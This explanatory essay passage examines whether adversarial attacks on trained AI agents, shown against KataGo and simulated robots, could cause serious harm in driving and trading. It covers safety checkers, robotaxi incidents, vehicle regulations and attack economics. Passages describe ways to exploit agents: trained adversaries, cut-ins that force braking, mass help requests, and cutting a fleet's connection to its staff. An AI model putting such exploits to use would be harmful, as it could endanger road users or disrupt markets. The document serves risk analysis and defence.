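
### Limits on a driving agent

A driving agent can have a separate program that checks each planned movement against fixed rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with a safer action, such as braking. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed rules of this kind in 2017. A simplified version of their minimum distance behind another car is

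d = vt + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and b its braking rate, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking rate of the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the one in front can brake at 8, then d is about 11 metres.

The checker works even if the policy has a weakness nobody has found. If an attacker's driving makes the policy accelerate towards the car in front, the checker still brakes. Engineers can also inspect the checker's rules directly.

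However, the checker needs accurate information. If the car's perception software misses a motorcycle, a checker that uses the same software will miss it too, so it's safer to give the checker its own sensor, such as radar. The checker's braking rule also lets other drivers force the car to brake. Someone who cuts in 6 metres ahead can trigger it every time, and hard braking could cause a crash with the car behind. That danger is usually smaller than the one the checker prevents, but an attacker may be trying to cause it.

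A safe stop has the same weakness, since Demontis and colleagues note that an attacker could make a driving agent cause a traffic jam as well as a crash. People have already used safe stops to trap robotaxis. Even without an attacker, a car can choose badly where and when to stop. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misjudged the kind of collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a crash.

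Remote assistance can help when the software can't work out what to do. At Waymo, staff respond to queries from the car and suggest a route, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. The number of staff limits how many cars can get help at once. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help every five hours, about seven people can handle the requests. If every car suddenly needs two minutes of help six times an hour, the company needs 200 people.

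Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some asked staff to confirm this first. The company said the surge in requests caused delays, which added to congestion. An attacker who made many cars ask for help at once might have the same effect. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could proceed more decisively.

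After an incident, a developer can recall the software and update every car, often without a workshop visit. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other because both had wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo updated its fleet by mid-January. One mistake can affect many cars, and although a developer can correct them all quickly, a recall comes too late to prevent the first harm.

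### What vehicle rules require

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that adopt them, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not the United States. Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, requires manufacturers to identify and reduce cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, and to monitor and respond to attacks. In the EU, it has applied to all new cars since July 2024. Regulation No. 156 covers software updates, which need strong protection because someone who took over the update system could change the software in every car it serves.

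Regulation No. 155 concerns threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components. It clearly covers an intruder who alters camera data. It fits less well when someone stands in front of the car or cuts in at a chosen moment, because the components still work as designed.

Regulation No. 157, also from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, with a driver ready to take over. It defines which cut-ins the car must handle. The car has to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle, provided the vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before impact is more than

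v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the other vehicle is 10 metres a second slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. This gives testers a clear way to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. A car could pass a set of standard cut-ins and still fail at an unusual one within the limit, so a developer could use the same formula to decide which crashes should earn a trained adversary a reward.

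Broader UN rules for automated driving, in draft by early 2026, rely more on a *safety case*, in which the manufacturer presents evidence that the system is safe enough. A safety case suits trained policies better than a fixed list of manoeuvres, because no list can cover everything they might face. How well it protects against attackers will depend on whether authorities accept random tests alone or also ask for evidence from adversarial tests.

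US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. The agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and can order recalls. States add their own rules; for example, since July 2026 a California law has let emergency officials tell driverless-car companies to keep their fleets out of an area. That could help when a crowd or a fire blocks the streets, if the company can distinguish a real order from a fake one.

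## Why a failure harmless in a game can be serious elsewhere

When KataGo loses to an adversary, the next game starts on an empty board and nobody is worse off. Wang and colleagues warned that similar failures in trading or driving could have dire consequences, but they tested only Go, so the warning depends on an argument. It has six premises:

1. An agent with excellent average results can still have severe hidden failures.
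2. An attacker can find such a failure at an acceptable cost.
3. Someone gains by using it.
4. In markets and traffic, nobody can undo the loss by starting again.
5. Many copies of an agent share the same weakness.
6. Safeguards will not always contain the result.

A single serious loss requires every premise except the fifth, which affects how far the damage spreads.

### 1. Good averages can hide severe failures

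The best evidence for this comes from KataGo and the simulated robots, which did well against ordinary opponents but badly against trained adversaries. Human experts seem to have fewer such weaknesses. Gleave found the robots' losses surprising because professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, while the robots lost to opponents that could barely play.

Some people regard the Go result as a curiosity. They think that KataGo misjudges large loops of stones because of the type of neural network it uses, that more training will probably solve the problem, and that a flaw in a Go program does no harm anyway.

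The first part of this view has not held up. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks overcame both extra training and a different type of network, and one of them, the gift attack, didn't involve a loop. On the second part, Wang and colleagues reply that Go matters as an example because it shows that a more capable system is not always more robust.

Their reply makes a convincing case that the flaw is hard to fix, but it doesn't show that trading and driving agents have equally serious flaws. Many of the policies attacked in driving experiments were small and had little training, and some crashed often even without an attack. A closer parallel is the simulated car that Feng and colleagues tested, which crashed far more often after the surrounding traffic was trained to drive dangerously. Some of those crashes may have been unavoidable rather than failures by the car.

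### Failures by chance and by choice

Suppose a driving agent always fails in a situation that arises once in a million encounters with other road users. Over 100 million encounters, it will fail about 100 times. But an attacker who can create the situation at will can make the agent fail as often as they choose.

The expected number of failures is

Np + As,

where N is the number of ordinary encounters, p is the chance that the situation arises in any one of them, A is the number of times an attacker tries to create it, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. In this example, Np is 100. An attacker who succeeds 10% of the time would need 1,000 attempts to cause another 100 failures. Those attempts would make up only about 0.001% of all the agent's encounters.

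If the agent had one encounter per mile and one failure in 100 killed someone, chance failures would cause about one death per 100 million miles. The agent would therefore look about as safe as a human driver in the United States until the attacker's 1,000 attempts doubled the number of deaths. The increase could be larger if the attacker chose places where failures were especially dangerous.

This reasoning applies only to situations that an attacker can create. If the agent fails only when low sun, a wet road and a white trailer coincide, the attacker has to wait for the right light and weather.

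A large fleet also gives its developer more chances to find a flaw before an attacker does. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million trips would occur about every two weeks without any attacker, and the company could fix the problem if it noticed.

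### 2. Attackers can find the failures at acceptable cost

KataGo's adversary trained against a freely available copy of KataGo that never changed. Trading firms and robotaxi companies keep their policies private and often update them. Within days of San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company was updating its whole fleet.

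Secrecy and updates can make an attack unprofitable. If C is the cost of searching for a flaw, r the chance of finding one, g the profit from each day of using it and n the number of days before it stops working, the search pays on average only if

r × n × g > C.

Suppose searching for a flaw in a trading agent costs an attacker $200,000 and has a 20% chance of success, and exploiting the flaw earns $2,000 per trading day. The flaw would have to remain usable for more than 500 trading days, or about two years, for the attacker to expect a profit. A firm that retrains its agent every month would probably be a poor target, if retraining removed the flaw.

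Retraining may not remove the flaw, however. KataGo's developers trained it against loops for more than a year, and an updated adversary still beat it. If the same flaw works against ten firms and each is equally profitable to attack, the attacker needs only 50 days.

Some flaws are also much easier to find than others. Larsen and Veiby found one just by trading, although it was in a hand-written rule. On the road, anyone can guess that a robotaxi will stop for a person standing in front of it. Finding a way to make one crash would be much harder, because the attacker would have to experiment on public streets while the car's cameras recorded each attempt.

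The effort of finding an attack is therefore worthwhile for someone who wants to delay a robotaxi, and may be worthwhile for someone who can exploit many similar trading agents. There is much less evidence that an outsider could feasibly search for an attack that causes a crash.

### 3. Someone gains by using them

In trading, an attacker can profit directly by selling to an agent that overpays. People who block or damage robotaxis rarely make money from it. Their motives seem to include anger, protest and amusement.

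Some opposition to robotaxis is economic. Before a hearing on the San Francisco power cut, union members protested on behalf of Uber and Lyft drivers who feared losing their jobs, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that residents of Wuhan, China, protested in 2024 because they feared robotaxis would put taxi drivers out of work. Although these protests were not attacks on cars, they suggest that better driving alone won't end the hostility, since a safer robotaxi threatens the same jobs.

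An attacker's motive affects which defences work. A trader seeking profit will stop when the attack costs more than it earns, so a firm can discourage them by making the attack expensive. Someone who enjoys trapping cars may carry on anyway. A market manipulator also has good reason to hide, since the trick stops working once the victim notices it, whereas a protester usually wants people to notice.

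A strong objection to predictions of frequent, deliberate crashes is that many people have a motive to cause harm and never act on it. Anyone can drop a rock from a bridge onto a human driver's car, for example, but very few people do. A flaw in a driving agent would provide another way to kill without making anyone want to. However, a crash caused through the agent might look like the agent's own mistake, which would lower the attacker's risk of punishment.

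The objection is weaker for minor attacks, because a few people can carry out many of them. If one person in 100,000 were an attacker, a city of a million people would have ten. If each attacker caused roughly 30 incidents, the number Waymo linked to one man in Denver, the city would have about 300.

### 4. Nobody can undo the loss by starting again

Developers can let a game-playing agent lose a million times while it learns, but a single failure on the road can be fatal. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

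US investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to reduce false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

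The other often-cited accident happened in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked the company's permit, and Cruise eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A software update could correct the fault but not undo the woman's injuries or save the company.

Both accidents show how much harm a mistake by a driving system can do, though neither was an attack or evidence of a flaw in a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

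Financial losses are easier to reverse. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier. Some were at a penny or less and others at $100,000, according to the official findings that TraderPlanet quotes. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator cancelled these trades later that day.

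The cancellations covered only moves of more than 60%, so someone who sold at 50% below the earlier price had to accept the loss. An attacker who takes $20 at a time would never come near that threshold. Knight Capital, whose faulty software traded mostly at ordinary prices, bore most of its loss. Even a company that reimburses its customers, as Bankr promised to do after a theft, has to find the money.

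### 5. Many copies share one weakness

Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, about ten will stall each day, and a day with 100 stalled cars is almost impossible. If they all share one fault that has a 1% chance of appearing each day, the average is still ten, but on about one day in 100 all 1,000 cars stall together. A city can cope with ten stalled cars much more easily than with 1,000.

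Robotaxis have already stopped in large numbers. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights but also stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo. People had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that another car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire.

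Stalled cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. Handling each car's request for help separately could make that harder.

On March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on city streets in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says that drivers behind the stopped cars caused several rear-end collisions. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

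These stoppages were accidents and don't show that the cars shared a flaw in a trained policy. In San Francisco, the cars depended on the same traffic lights, mobile network and remote staff. In *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Jacobs mentions a software recall that is a better example of a shared fault in behaviour. Waymo issued it in December 2025 because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

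Different trading programs can together make a crisis worse. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the Flash Crash to an automated program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the findings as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

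That rule assumes that high volume means plenty of buyers. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, were raising the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, while absorbing very little of what the program sold. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

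According to the summary quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The program followed a hand-written rule, and the regulators' findings, published years before Sarao was charged, did not describe the crash as an attack. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several traders rejected the regulators' explanation that the large sale caused the crash.

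The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and react similarly to a shock. It also warns that a weakness in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the same risk. About half of the firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, so they might not recognize such a weakness.

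The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that participants in an industry workshop noted that firms can have similar vulnerabilities even when their models differ, because they depend on the same things. For example, two trading agents with different networks might both read the same false news report.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes that firms have not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that endangers the financial system. She expects the risk to grow, perhaps quickly. The Bank is working with authorities abroad on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would start to copy one another's behaviour.

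People also act alike, so the fifth premise is true of them as well as of agents. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a small number of hedge funds using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. If they all had to sell at once, they could disrupt those markets whether or not they used AI. But agents may be able to match each other more closely than people can. Two fund managers with the same strategy may sell on different days, whereas two copies of a policy that receive the same input have the same chance of choosing each action.

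### 6. Safeguards will not always contain the result

The Flash Crash suggests that safeguards can work quickly but may cover too little of the market. An automatic rule paused trading in the index futures for five seconds, which was enough to break the cycle, and their price soon began to recover. However, the rule covered only futures, and individual shares continued to trade at absurd prices for several more minutes.

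On the road, a safeguard such as an automatic stop can itself be dangerous. Wuhan police said that a system fault had probably caused Baidu's cars to stop. According to the Chinese news article, the cars lost contact with a central computer, which triggered a safe stop wherever they were. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The car's emergency button and telephone brought no effective help, and traffic police had to rescue passengers.

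Human help can fail when many cars need it at once. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that about 70 people were available at any time to assist its cars worldwide. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars, so there was roughly one person for every 36.

In explaining the San Francisco stoppage, Waymo focuses on the backlog of requests for help, while CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, said at the time that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required one. If he is right, a rule meant to keep people in control made the stoppage worse.

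An attacker who cut the connection between a fleet and its staff could stop many cars without manipulating any car's driving policy. This would be an ordinary network attack, so training the driving agent better wouldn't prevent it. A draft Chinese standard, finished in June 2026, requires cars to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance by themselves.

Operators learn from these events, but new circumstances can still cause failures. On July 4, 2026, six months after the power cut, heavy traffic after a fireworks display left dozens of Waymo cars stranded in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). When heavy rain flooded streets that November, the company reduced its fleet in advance and then paused its service. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area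 robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* mentions only two cars that got stuck. A company can withdraw its cars before a forecast storm, but it is unlikely to have any warning of an attack.

### The sceptical case

The strongest reason to doubt that such failures can be serious outside games is that there is no confirmed case of anyone exploiting a flaw in a reinforcement-learning policy while it was trading in a real market or driving on a public road. The known attacks on systems in use involved hand-written rules, language models, or robotaxis whose software the public knows little about.

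The absence of known attacks in trading is weak evidence that they wouldn't work. The Bank of England said in 2025 that autonomous AI trading did not yet seem widespread, so there may have been few targets. A firm that lost money to such an attack might also not notice, or might keep quiet to protect its reputation. The absence is stronger evidence in driving, because Waymo's cars make hundreds of thousands of trips a week and people often film what goes wrong. If other drivers could easily trick these cars into crashing, and many wanted to, there would probably be some clear cases by now.

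Attackers may also have easier options. A thief can steal a password, and a vandal can stop a driverless car with a traffic cone, so neither has any reason to spend months training an adversary. Sophisticated attacks are therefore less likely for now, although they could become more attractive as companies block the simpler ones.

The law also deters attackers, since an exchange knows which broker sent each order and robotaxis film the people around them. But punishment can be slow, and US authorities took years to charge Sarao. The threat of punishment also does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught, or who lives in a country that won't extradite them.

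A sceptic can also point out that a single serious loss requires five premises to be true at once. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, sure of all five. The sceptic is right that a chain of plausible steps is not a certainty, but this calculation applies to one agent. If only 1% of agents had a flaw that met all the conditions, a group of 500 would still include about five of them.

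People can be exploited too. The Emulex hoax fooled investors long before anyone traded with a language model, and fraudsters brake suddenly in front of human drivers to stage accidents and claim insurance money. An agent should therefore be compared with the person it replaces. A driver who has fallen for a trick once may be more careful next time, whereas a frozen policy will keep making the same mistake. However, a company can update thousands of cars in a few days, far faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers.

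When no one is attacking it, a self-driving car may be safer than a human driver. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. If the claim is true, attackers would have to do a lot of harm to cancel the benefit. For example, if human drivers would seriously injure 100 people over a certain distance and robotaxis would injure 20, attackers would have to cause more than 80 additional serious injuries to make robotaxis the more dangerous choice.

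Injury figures don't include other problems, such as a blocked ambulance. William White, a police officer in Austin, told *Fast Company* that robotaxis don't always cause problems, but the ones they do cause are much harder to deal with than those involving a human driver. An officer can tell a human driver to move.
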